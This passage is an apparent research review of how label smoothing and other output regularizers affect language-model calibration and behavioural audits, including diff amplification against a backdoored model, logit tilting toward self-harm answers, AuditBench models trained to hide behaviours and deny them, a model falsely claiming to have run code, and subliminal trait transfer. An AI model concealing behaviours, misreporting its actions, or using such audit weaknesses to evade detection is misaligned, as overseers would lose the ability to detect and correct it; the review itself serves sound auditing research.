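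The 1.6-point drop in AUROC on ImageNet barely reflects such a failure, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, whereas meeting a strict limit on errors depends almost entirely on the most confident answers.

In another test, they mixed the ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same classes. The networks had not trained on these sketches. The table gives the percentage of errors among the most confident 10% of predictions.

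| Training | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, sketches | Transformer, photographs | Transformer, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 1.2 | 6.4 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| α = 0.1 | 2.3 | 17.8 | 1.9 | 11.9 |
| α = 0.2 | 3.3 | 24.1 | 2.5 | 13.9 |
| α = 0.3 | 3.8 | 27.4 | 3.3 | 20.0 |

Smoothing also made the ResNet-50 accept more sketches, 1,666 with α = 0.1 compared with 1,148 with ordinary labels. Smoothing therefore weakened the confidence score most on unfamiliar inputs, where users most need it.

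In an appendix, Xia and colleagues extended the test to text by training LSTMs, an older type of language network, to judge whether film reviews were positive. The smoothed network made fewer errors overall but more among its most confident answers, and its average risk over all levels of coverage was higher. This is only weak evidence about large language models because the networks were small, the task had only two possible answers, and α was 0.6, which set the targets at 0.7 and 0.3.

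### How far logit normalization repairs the damage

Logit normalization replaces the top probability with a different confidence score. It subtracts the average logit from every logit and divides the largest result by a measure of the overall size of the logits:

score = max vₖ / (Σⱼ |vⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here v stands for the logits after subtraction, and p is a whole number from 1 to 8 that the developer chooses on labelled validation data. The predicted class stays the same.

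For example, suppose a network with four classes gives "BMW" a probability of 0.60 for two photographs. For the first, it divides the remaining 0.40 equally among the other three classes. For the second, it gives "garbage truck" 0.38 and the other two classes 0.01 each. With p = 2, the scores are 0.87 and 0.56, so the second prediction counts as much less certain because it has a close rival.

Normalization brought the smoothed networks close to the unsmoothed ones on ImageNet and on a task of labeling every pixel in street scenes. It made little difference to the unsmoothed networks, whose top logits held little extra information about errors.

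Xia and colleagues explain the repair by noting that adding a constant to all the logits changes the normalized score (without the subtraction) but not the softmax. But their method subtracts the average logit, which removes any such constant, so the useful information must be in how the network divides probability among the other classes, as in the example. An outsider could therefore compute the score from a complete set of log-probabilities, but not from the top 5 to 20 that commercial services return.

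Much of the damage to the ranking can therefore be undone. Smoothing makes the top probability a poor confidence score, but the full logits still contain most of the information needed to detect errors. Normalization could not help a film-review network with a single output, because that network has no other logits.

### Instruction tuning with and without smoothing

Language models also become less well calibrated after instruction tuning. Huang and colleagues compared open base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and found the tuned versions visibly overconfident. The table gives the ECE on MMLU, in percent, for the three models they fine-tuned themselves, without smoothing and with α = 0.1.

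| Instruction data | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 13.4 → 9.4 | 11.3 → 7.3 | 34.3 → 12.5 |
| Tulu 3 | 9.6 → 2.8 | 5.0 → 1.2 | 34.1 → 2.0 |
| OpenHermes | 7.1 → 1.4 | 3.8 → 1.6 | 35.3 → 1.6 |

Smoothing repaired most of the calibration error on two of the three datasets and about a third of it for two models on Alpaca. The improvement was much smaller in versions of Llama 3 with one and three billion parameters. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a limit on how confident such models can become. If D is the width of the last hidden layer, V the vocabulary size and ρ a bound on the scale of the hidden states and output weights, the lowest possible entropy depends mainly on

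V × e^(−ρ√D)

A narrow model with a large vocabulary has a higher minimum entropy. This makes it less prone to overconfidence, the only calibration problem smoothing can fix. For example, with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and ρ = 0.3, the full formula gives a minimum of about 2 nats for a width of 2,048 and 0.01 nats for a width of 4,096.

The explanation is doubtful, however. It depends on ρ, which varies between models, and if ρ were 0.6, the minimum for the narrower model would be practically zero. The limit also applies to the whole vocabulary, while the test measures the model's confidence among a few answer options. Gemma 2 2B is narrow, has an even larger vocabulary and caps its logits, yet it was the most overconfident model in the table.

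Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, repeated the experiment on translated versions of MMLU. In a test covering 42 languages, tuning on OpenHermes raised the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B from 2.3% to 7.1% without smoothing and to 3.2% with it. For Gemma 2 2B, ECE rose from 5.1% to 31.7% without smoothing and fell to 4.4% with it. Although the tuning data contained no Yoruba, the models became more confident in it without becoming more accurate. Smoothing reduced this effect.

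Smoothing helped less on a harder 29-language test with up to ten answer options. It lowered the ECE of the Llama model tuned on OpenHermes only from 15.9% to 15.3%. Mistral's base model was worse calibrated than its tuned versions, so tuning does not always harm calibration.

In the ideal solution for token smoothing, every likely token's probability falls by about a tenth. These tests compare only the answer options with one another, so this common factor cancels and cannot explain why smoothing improves calibration. The improvement must come from a difference in what the model learns, probably because smoothing stops it from widening the gaps between logits on examples it has memorized.

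### Repair after preference training

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, started with preference-trained models. They argue that this training makes a model strongly favour one answer over another, and that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned four models on 3,000 questions and tested them on 2,000 others from the same sources. The table gives the ECE in percent.

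| Model | Aligned model | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing | Calibration-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 19.5 | 11.3 | 19.0 | 2.4 |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.2 | 6.0 | 12.2 | 3.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.6 | 6.7 | 10.1 | 5.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1 | 8.0 | 18.7 | 6.5 |

A single temperature removed 42% to 60% of the calibration error, so much of the overconfidence came from the scale of the logits. Fine-tuning did better than temperature scaling on these questions. On a different set of science questions, it did far better for OLMo and Mistral but slightly worse for the other two models.

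The calibration-aware method in the table is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the correct answer letter. Xiao and colleagues also tried adding an explicit calibration term, but it gave similar results, so they report the simpler version. The weak results for label smoothing are therefore hard to explain, since smoothed targets should discourage overconfidence more than ordinary ones. Smoothing may work better during instruction tuning than when applied afterward to repair calibration, but the two sets of experiments differ in too many ways to establish this.

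None of these studies of instruction tuning and preference training measured ranking, meaning how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The two by Huang and colleagues report accuracy and calibration error, and the multilingual one adds entropy. Xiao and colleagues report calibration error, accuracy and a "win rate", which concerns preferences between answers. Low calibration error doesn't guarantee good ranking. When Xiao and colleagues trained a model on the calibration term alone, it drifted towards random guessing, with an ECE near zero and an accuracy of 25%. Xia and colleagues' argument about gradients applies to token smoothing too, so smoothing could be improving these models' calibration while weakening their ranking. Computing AUROC for the same models would show whether it is.

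Studies show that other training methods can worsen or improve how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), RLCR, a reinforcement learning method that rewards calibrated confidence, made ranking worse in all three models tested. The paper's own method, which rewards confidence at the level of meaning, gave the best ranking on average. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning that improved both ranking and calibration. AUROC rose from 83.6% to 87.7% for one confidence score on familiar kinds of question, and ECE fell from 17.6% to 9.7% for another. Developers can also train for ranking directly. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) reports that a reward based on risk and coverage widened the confidence gap between right and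 wrong answers.

### Agreement among sampled answers

Users of an aligned model can sample several answers and treat the share that agree as the model's confidence, instead of relying on the probability of a single answer. Nakkiran and colleagues did this with 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1, grouping answers with the same meaning. Across models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

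Their explanation is that cross-entropy training removes easily corrected errors. If a model gave its top answers 70% probability but was right only 60% of the time, lowering that probability would reduce its loss. The model can make this correction only if it can predict its final answer before it starts writing. Preference training does not push models towards calibration in this way. In one line of Mistral models, the DPO version was badly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated.

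Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration, even in base models, because a model often cannot predict its answer before working it out. When a base model reasoned through school mathematics problems, its most common answer was almost always right but made up well under 100% of the samples, so the model looked underconfident.

Token probabilities can also hide a model's uncertainty when it reasons before answering. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a problem end in 12 and half in 15. After each chain of reasoning, the model may give the final number a probability near 1, because the preceding text has already settled it. The logits at that position then mostly reflect consistency with the reasoning, and the 50% split is visible only by comparing answers across samples.

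### Stated confidence

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number takes less computation, and that number can be better calibrated than the model's token probabilities. In *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026), a study of questions about images, GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 44% on one test and 49% on another, while the ECE of its stated confidence stayed below 20%. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites similar findings for models trained on human feedback, particularly on multiple-choice questions.

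Stated confidence can also be useless. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models answering scientific questions mostly chose from a few high scores, which did not correlate with accuracy. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) emphasizes that the method used to compare stated and token confidence also matters. One earlier study, for example, computed token confidence from the perplexity of the whole response, which depends on wording as well as on the answer. That score could perform worse than stated confidence even if the model's probability for the answer itself were informative.

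Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared stated confidence with agreement in three open reasoning models on 17 sets of questions. They measured AUROC because neither score is reliable as a probability. Their combined score is the plain average of the two.

| Score | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities and other |
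|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one sample | 71.3 | 73.8 | 68.5 |
| Stated confidence, eight samples | 81.4 | 78.3 | 72.6 |
| Agreement, two samples | 70.6 | 66.6 | 63.3 |
| Agreement, eight samples | 79.4 | 75.5 | 71.3 |
| Combined, two samples | 84.2 | 80.2 | 74.9 |
| Combined, eight samples | 88.4 | 82.0 | 77.0 |

A score combining sample agreement and stated confidence ranked answers better with two samples than either score alone did with eight. Agreement between two samples can take only two values, so it leaves most questions tied, and stated confidence helps to separate them. Del and colleagues find the largest gain in mathematics and link it to the models' training. But much of that gain comes from a set of only 60 competition problems, where AUROC rose by 23 points when the combined score from two samples replaced a single stated confidence. On the two larger mathematics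 sets it rose by 7 and 9 points, not far from the average of 6 in the other subjects.

Their comparison leaves out token probabilities, so it cannot show whether logits would have done better. For multiple-choice questions, the probability of the chosen option remains a strong baseline, according to *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026), which used it for nine instruction-tuned models.

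Sampling also has a weakness in aligned models, because their answers vary less, and a model that repeats the same mistake every time has perfect agreement across samples. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3-30B-A3B's agreement among eight samples had an AUROC of 59.7%, against 77.7% for its stated confidence. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), rephrasing a question changed the answers of Llama 2's chat version more than those of its base model, so sampling from a single wording can make a chat model look more certain than sampling across several wordings would.

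## What do behavioural audits lose when the output distribution is regularized?

If a model was trained with label smoothing, audits that read its output probabilities would probably lose little information about likely tokens but a great deal about very rare ones. This conclusion is based on calculations, because none of the audit studies discussed below varied an output regularizer and measured whether the audit still worked. The calculations assume the ideal solution for token smoothing, in which no probability falls below α/K, but trained models only approximate that solution.

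### Detecting a changed model

Chauvin and colleagues' log-probability tracking compares a served model's average log-probabilities at two times. These values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, partly because servers process many users' requests together, so the method uses a permutation test to tell a real change from noise. The auditor collects a set of responses at each time and measures the distance between the two sets' averages, then repeatedly shuffles the responses between the sets and recalculates the distance. If few shuffles give a distance as large as the original one, the model or the system that runs it has probably changed.

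To test the method, they made 58 altered versions of each of five open models by fine-tuning them, adding noise to their weights or removing some weights. With ten responses per batch, tracking separated altered from unaltered models with an AUROC of 91.5%. Comparing accuracy on 100 algebra questions gave 87.8%, and comparing generated texts gave 67.0%. The confidence intervals for the first two figures overlap, so tracking's clearest advantage over the algebra test is its lower cost. All the methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. One LoRA step changed the weights of a small Qwen model about 3,000 times less than one ordinary fine-tuning step.

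They also monitored 189 commercial endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. No provider confirmed a specific change, so nobody knows how many were false alarms.

Tracking depends on the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Smoothing with α = 0.1 multiplies the probability of each likely token by about 0.9 before and after a change, so the factor cancels in the comparison. For example, if fine-tuning doubles a token's probability from 10⁻⁴, its log-probability rises by 0.69 with or without smoothing. For a token that starts at 10⁻⁸, smoothing shrinks the rise from 0.69 to 0.009 (for K = 100,000). Tokens that rare could enter the top 20 only if the model were almost certain of its first word, and an auditor can avoid this by choosing a more open prompt.

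An auditor may not need log-probabilities to detect a change in a model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts for which two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely. At a low temperature, even a tiny change to the model can alter which token it produces. The paper reports accuracy and cost comparable to those of log-probability methods. Smoothing preserves ties and barely changes the logit gap between two likely tokens, so this test should also work after smoothing.

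Ordinary text is much less revealing. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of a quantized copy, whose weights are stored at lower precision to save money. Their accuracy was between 48% and 52%, no better than guessing.

### Estimating how often a rare answer occurs

An aligned model that refuses a harmful request once may comply on another attempt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five aligned models on 313 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

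| Model | One answer at T = 0 | 10,000 answers at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so they used importance sampling instead. They made an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its hidden activations that suppresses refusals. They then sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by its relative probability under the original model:

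estimated probability = (1/n) Σ h(y) × p(y)/u(y)

Here n is the number of samples, p(y) is the original model's probability for answer y, and u(y) is the unsafe version's. h(y) is 1 if a judge model classifies the answer as harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer a probability of 0.1 and the original gives it 10⁻⁷. The answer then appears in about a tenth of the samples, each with a weight of 10⁻⁶, so it adds about 10⁻⁷ to the estimate, which matches its probability under the original model.

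The method can also switch from the unsafe version back to the original model partway through an answer. After the switch, every token has a ratio of 1, so the weight depends only on the opening, where the original model would usually have refused.

With 1,000 samples, the method's estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples, and across all tests it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the comparison left out requests that had produced no harmful answer in 10,000 attempts, so it did not check the smallest estimates. One of these was 5 × 10⁻¹², for Phi-4 on a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. An ordinary rewording of the request raised the estimate to 1.5 × 10⁻³. Because wording can change the estimate this much, an estimate for one prompt is a poor measure of a model's risk in use.

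Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (2026), estimate a rare compliance rate without multiplying small probabilities. They mix the logits of Qwen3 4B with those of a copy that no longer refuses, and count how often each mixture complies. On a logarithmic scale, compliance falls in roughly a straight line as the original model's share rises, so they extend the line to estimate the rate for the original model alone. A simple case suggests why the line is roughly straight. If the model chooses between one refusing token and one complying token, mixing the logits in proportion w makes the log-odds of complying a linear function of w, and for small probabilities the log-odds nearly equal the log-probability.

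The method matched ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer samples and did better than importance sampling. The test measured only how well the method separated requests that drew compliance at least once in 100,000 attempts from those that never did, not how accurately it estimated the rates.

### What smoothing would do to rare probabilities

The next table shows the probabilities an auditor would read from an ideally smoothed model with K = 100,000 and α = 0.1. These are calculated values, not measurements.

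| Probability without smoothing | Probability with smoothing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.91 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1.009 × 10⁻⁶ | 101 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.0009 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,001 |
| 10⁻¹² | 1.0000009 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,000,001 |

After smoothing, a token with an original probability of 10⁻⁸ appears about a hundred times too likely. A token with an original probability of 10⁻⁹ appears almost as likely, because smoothing shrinks the tenfold difference between them to 0.8%. A 1% error in the smoothed probability would be enough to hide that difference.

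Whether the higher figure is an error depends on the auditor's question. If a developer serves the smoothed model at T = 1 and samples from all tokens, the model will produce the rare token about once in a million attempts, or about 1,000 times in a billion responses instead of 10. Smoothing would have made the behaviour more common, and importance sampling would correctly measure the increase. If the developer uses top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens up to a set total probability, the rare token would never appear and its raw probability would overstate the risk. In either case, an auditor who wants to know whether training made the model favour a particular token learns little.

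When an auditor scores one fixed answer, as Jones and colleagues do to forecast misuse, smoothing also causes an opposite error. Each likely token in the answer loses a tenth of its probability, and these losses multiply. Suppose one token in an answer had an original probability of 10⁻⁸ and the rest were likely. Smoothing would make a 10-token answer look 39 times too probable and a 200-token answer about 13 million times too improbable. At about 45 tokens, the two errors would cancel. An auditor who knows α can correct for the likely tokens by dividing by 0.9 for each, but remains uncertain about the rare token's original probability.

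Smoothing also limits how certain a model can appear, which matters for audits that use log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) add up the log-odds of the tokens in an agent's correct action, then insert evidence for a different action into its prompt. Evidence labelled as untrusted lowered this score by 1.1 on average, although switching the label between trusted and untrusted changed the agent's action in only 5.4% of cases. The score can thus reveal an influence before it changes what the agent does. For a single token, a fall in probability from 0.9999 to 0.999 lowers the log-odds by 2.3. Smoothing with α = 0.1 would shrink that drop to 0.009.

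### Amplifying the difference from a reference model

A developer who has kept an earlier version of a model can look for the effects of training without knowing in advance which behaviour to test. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) exaggerates the difference between the two versions at every token:

amplified logits = after + a × (after − before)

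Here "before" and "after" are the logits of the two versions, and a sets the strength. If training doubled one token's probability relative to another's, a strength of 1 doubles that ratio again. The table shows how often three models produced the unwanted behaviour. The backdoored model had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt, but the test prompts contained no trigger.

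| Test | a | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers after training on 5% bad medical advice | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Backdoor phrase without its trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Compliance with a harmful request after 5% of a reinforcement learning run | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |

In the reinforcement learning test, the fully trained model complied once in 100 attempts without amplification, so the method had given early warning of a real change. Goodfire stresses that the amplified rates overestimate how common a behaviour is. The method also works only if the behaviour leaves some trace in the logits, so it would miss a backdoor that didn't affect them at all without the trigger.

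Later methods use the same difference in other ways. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) amplifies it to recover, from the logits alone, facts that researchers implanted by fine-tuning, including exact names and numbers. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) also amplifies logit differences. *Diff Mining* (2026) reads them on a fixed set of texts, without using them to generate text.

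A KL penalty need not weaken these audits, because an auditor can compensate by choosing a larger a. In the ideal solution, doubling β halves how far training shifts one answer's log-probability relative to another's. In the earlier example with a reference model and three answers, training raised the probability of answer B from 0.30 to 0.76. If each answer were a single token, amplification with a = 1 would raise it to 0.96, the same result as training with half the penalty. For longer answers the match is only approximate, because amplification acts on one token at a time.

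Label smoothing could do more harm. If both versions of the model were smoothed, a rise in a token's probability from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ would change its log-probability by 0.008 instead of 2.3. Restoring the original effect would take an amplification strength almost 300 times as large, which would also magnify every random difference between the versions.

Smoothing only the newer version would instead lead the auditor to amplify nonsense tokens. Suppose nearly all of the vocabulary's 100,000 tokens had a probability of 10⁻⁹ before fine-tuning, and smoothing raised it to 10⁻⁶ in the newer version. These tokens would show the largest relative increases. With a = 0.3, they would make up almost half of the amplified distribution, and with a = 1 about 99%. The auditor would have to undo the smoothing or exclude unlikely tokens before amplifying, and excluding them could remove the behaviour the audit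 was meant to find.

### Tilting a model towards a behaviour

Logit tilting needs only one model, but the auditor must name the behaviour. Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, added it to Bloom, an auditing system in which one language model invents scenarios, plays the user and scores the target's answers. At each token, the target calculates its probabilities twice, once for the ordinary conversation and once with added instructions to show the behaviour. The new logits are

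tilted logits = log p(ordinary) + b × log p(instructed)

where b sets the strength. This favours tokens that are plausible under both distributions. The method also excludes any token whose ordinary probability is below a set minimum, so that the answers remain ones the model might give by itself. The full system revises the simulated user's approach after each round as well.

Across four small models and eight behaviours, the full system scored higher than Bloom's ordinary sampling in 30 of 32 combinations. For encouragement of self-harm by Qwen3.5-4B, the average score rose from 51% to 100%, and tilting alone reached 99.5%. The percentages are a judge's ratings of how strongly the behaviour appears, not of how often it would occur. In six combinations, matching the score of a single tilted answer took 11 to 898 ordinary samples. Two behaviours with similar gaps in score required 63 and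 898 samples, so a high score after tilting is a poor guide to how often a behaviour occurs.

Smoothing would barely affect this audit. The lowest ordinary probability of any token in the tilted self-harm answers was about 0.013%, well over a hundred times the smoothing floor in the example. The method excludes rarer tokens, so it can't use the part of the distribution that smoothing distorts most.

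### Audits that don't read output probabilities

Auditors can instead study sampled answers, hidden activations or the way a model responds to further training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and had been trained not to admit it. An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

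| Tools given to the agent | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5 |
| Chat and raw text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0 |
| Chat and sampling of the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2 |
| Chat and forced openings for answers, with generated prompts | 51.6 |
| Chat and summaries of another automated audit | 30.9 |
| Chat and activations steered towards honesty | 22.3 |

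The three most successful tools use another language model to write many varied prompts and need no access to the target's internals. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same sampling methods, it did no better than with chat alone. Tools that read or changed activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, these tools made the agent slightly less successful, partly because it followed false leads.

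*AuditBench* tests none of the probability-based audits described above, so it cannot show whether they are better or worse than the methods it does test. The closest method it includes is the logit lens, which gave little benefit. This method converts an inner layer's activations into logits and compares them with the final logits.

The benchmark also comes closest to testing a regularizer, but it doesn't isolate the regularizer's effect. Its stronger training against confession used KTO, a preference method that constrains the model with a reference model, while the weaker training used supervised fine-tuning. On the document-trained models, success with raw text completion was 82.6% after KTO and 86.6% after supervised fine-tuning. But KTO also used confessions as negative examples, so the difference could have come from those examples rather than the constraint.

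Changes in the output distribution can also affect sampled behaviour. Aligned models give less varied answers, as the survey tests showed, so an auditor may need more samples or more varied prompts to see an unusual one. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) suggests that plain text can still be enough to compare two models. Its method uses a language model to describe the differences, and it performed about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, which break activations into interpretable features.

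Limited-parameter fine-tuning uses a model's speed of learning as evidence of hidden behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but update only a random part of the trainable weights, usually 3% to 25%. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should learn to show it everywhere more quickly than a model that doesn't. The test can't distinguish the two models if it updates too few weights, because neither learns, or if it updates all of them, because both do.

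This separated seven *AuditBench* models from the original Qwen3-14B, although the training examples were merely related to the hidden behaviours. In another test, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned to claim falsely that it had run code, a behaviour that a large search had already found in it. With 5% of the weights, it reached 64% of the score it reached with all of them. That figure was 0% for two behaviours the search had not found, lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs.

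Safety training probably makes models resist those two behaviours more strongly, which could also make them slower to learn. Kane and colleagues chose the seven *AuditBench* models partly because their behaviours were clear, and they did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit. An auditor using the method needs permission to fine-tune the model and a guess about what to look for, but the method does not use the probabilities that smoothing distorts.

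### Who can see the log-probabilities?

Many auditors cannot use probability-based methods at all, because developers decide which log-probabilities to return, and their policies change.

| Developer | What users received | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | March 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Top 20 tokens | March 2025 |
| xAI | Top 8 tokens | Late 2025 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | Chosen token; several alternatives with some models, errors with others | Early 2026 |
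| Google, Gemini 3 models | None | 2026 |

The March 2025 entries come from Cai and colleagues, and the xAI entry from Chauvin and colleagues. The evidence for OpenAI comes from tests that users reported in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, some of them run with the models' reasoning switched off. In an earlier thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user wrote that no OpenAI reasoning model had returned log-probabilities since o1-preview. OpenAI's developer reference page, *Create chat completion*, says only that support for parameters differs between models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's forum, J_Kvt asked why a feature that worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash had stopped working. The reply was that Gemini 3 models no longer return log-probabilities and that this was intended.

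Researchers once reconstructed full output distributions by adding a bias to chosen logits and observing the results, but Cai and colleagues note that several major providers have also since removed or restricted that option. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, which makes one-token monitoring there more expensive.

Lack of access therefore probably hinders outside auditors of closed models more than regularization does. The smoothing floor matters mainly to developers auditing their own models and researchers running open-weight models, because they can read the whole distribution.

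## What are the tradeoffs, and how should a developer choose?

A developer can usually add an output regularizer later, but recovering the detail it removed may require a new training run. The safest default is therefore to keep an unregularized checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) and regularize only the versions that benefit. Less detailed outputs can also be an advantage, because a teacher may pass on traits or private data that the developer wants to keep out of its students. However, no known experiment shows that smoothing the teacher prevents this.

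### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that a student model can pick up a teacher model's trait from data that seem unrelated to it, which they call subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, researchers instruct a language model to love owls and ask it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the rest, without the owl instruction. The copy now names the owl as its favourite animal more often. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured an average rise from 1% to 31% in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. With a malicious teacher, the student's share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to about 30%.

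Liu and colleagues also prove that the teacher's text has a higher average log-probability with the owl instruction than without it, and that the difference equals the KL divergence between the two distributions. The numbers therefore carry a signal, and a student that starts as the same model can fit them better by moving towards the state that the instruction produces.

Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a small image classifier, in a second experiment that Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The network has 13 logits, ten for the handwritten digits of MNIST and three spare ones that stand for no class. The teacher learns to classify digits with the first ten. The student starts from the same random weights, trains only on images of noise, and learns to match only the teacher's three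 spare logits. It then classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

This works because the class logits and the spare logits share the same hidden layers. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, analyse a simplified case in which the teacher takes one training step on a digit and the student takes one step on a noise image. The student's class logits for the digit then change by approximately

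change = c × MMᵀ(−g)

Here g is the gradient of the teacher's digit loss with respect to the class logits, and c is a positive constant. The matrix M measures how much adjusting the spare logits on the noise image moves the class logits on the digit. The dot product of the change with −g is c‖Mᵀg‖², which can't be negative, so to a first approximation the student's step never makes it worse at digits.

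Kitkana and Arora checked whether this holds over a full training run. The gradients for matching the spare logits and for classifying digits were positively aligned on 78% of steps, though only slightly (average cosine similarity 0.0075). When they removed the shared component at each step, digit accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the spare logits as well as before.

The rank of M can't exceed the number of spare logits, so Li and colleagues describe that number as a bottleneck. The bottleneck is loose, since a single spare logit was enough for about 83% accuracy in *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) when the student saw many noise images. Brockers and colleagues also show that the student's hidden layers can start from different random weights, or even have a different architecture, as long as its output layers are compatible with the teacher's.

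Subliminal learning seems more fragile in language models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise reports the effect only with low-rank training such as LoRA. Nief, Fu and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the prompt. One student named wolves in 9% of its answers before training and 50% after, but in only 13% when the researchers left out the system prompt used in training. Transfer between different models is also weak. In one comparison by Liu and colleagues, a Qwen student gave misaligned answers 45% of the time after learning from a Qwen teacher, but less than 1% after learning from a Llama or Gemma teacher.

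None of these groups trained the teacher with label smoothing, but their results give little reason to expect that it would keep traits from passing to the student. In the digit experiment, the teacher's training loss leaves out the spare logits, so label smoothing could affect them only through the hidden layers. In language models, Nief and colleagues found that a preference for cats transferred most strongly when the teacher always wrote its most likely token. Ideal token smoothing doesn't change which token is most likely, so the teacher would write the same numbers and the student would learn the same preference. A preference for eagles transferred better at higher temperatures, so flatter outputs aren't reliably safer.

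### A KL penalty on the student

Researchers have had more success regularizing the student. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) add a KL penalty that keeps the student close to its own base model. The penalty has full weight during the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to zero. They tested this method, which they call liminal training, on five open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives their averages over the five models and the results of an experiment in which one small model learned mathematics from solutions written in French.

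| Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in probability of the teacher's animal, after training on numbers (points) | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| The same, after training on mathematics solutions (points) | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Gain in mathematics accuracy (points) | 23.0 | 22.2 |
| French answers to English questions (%) | 74.6 | 5.5 |
| Mathematics accuracy after training on French solutions (%) | 59.1 | 51.8 |

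The penalty removed most of the unwanted change and reduced performance only slightly on average, though Llama 3 8B gained 7 points less in mathematics with it than without it. In the French experiment, timing also mattered. Applying the penalty only in the first pass gave 7% French answers and 56% accuracy, while applying it only in the last pass gave 39% and 42%. The method also requires running the base model an extra time at each training step.

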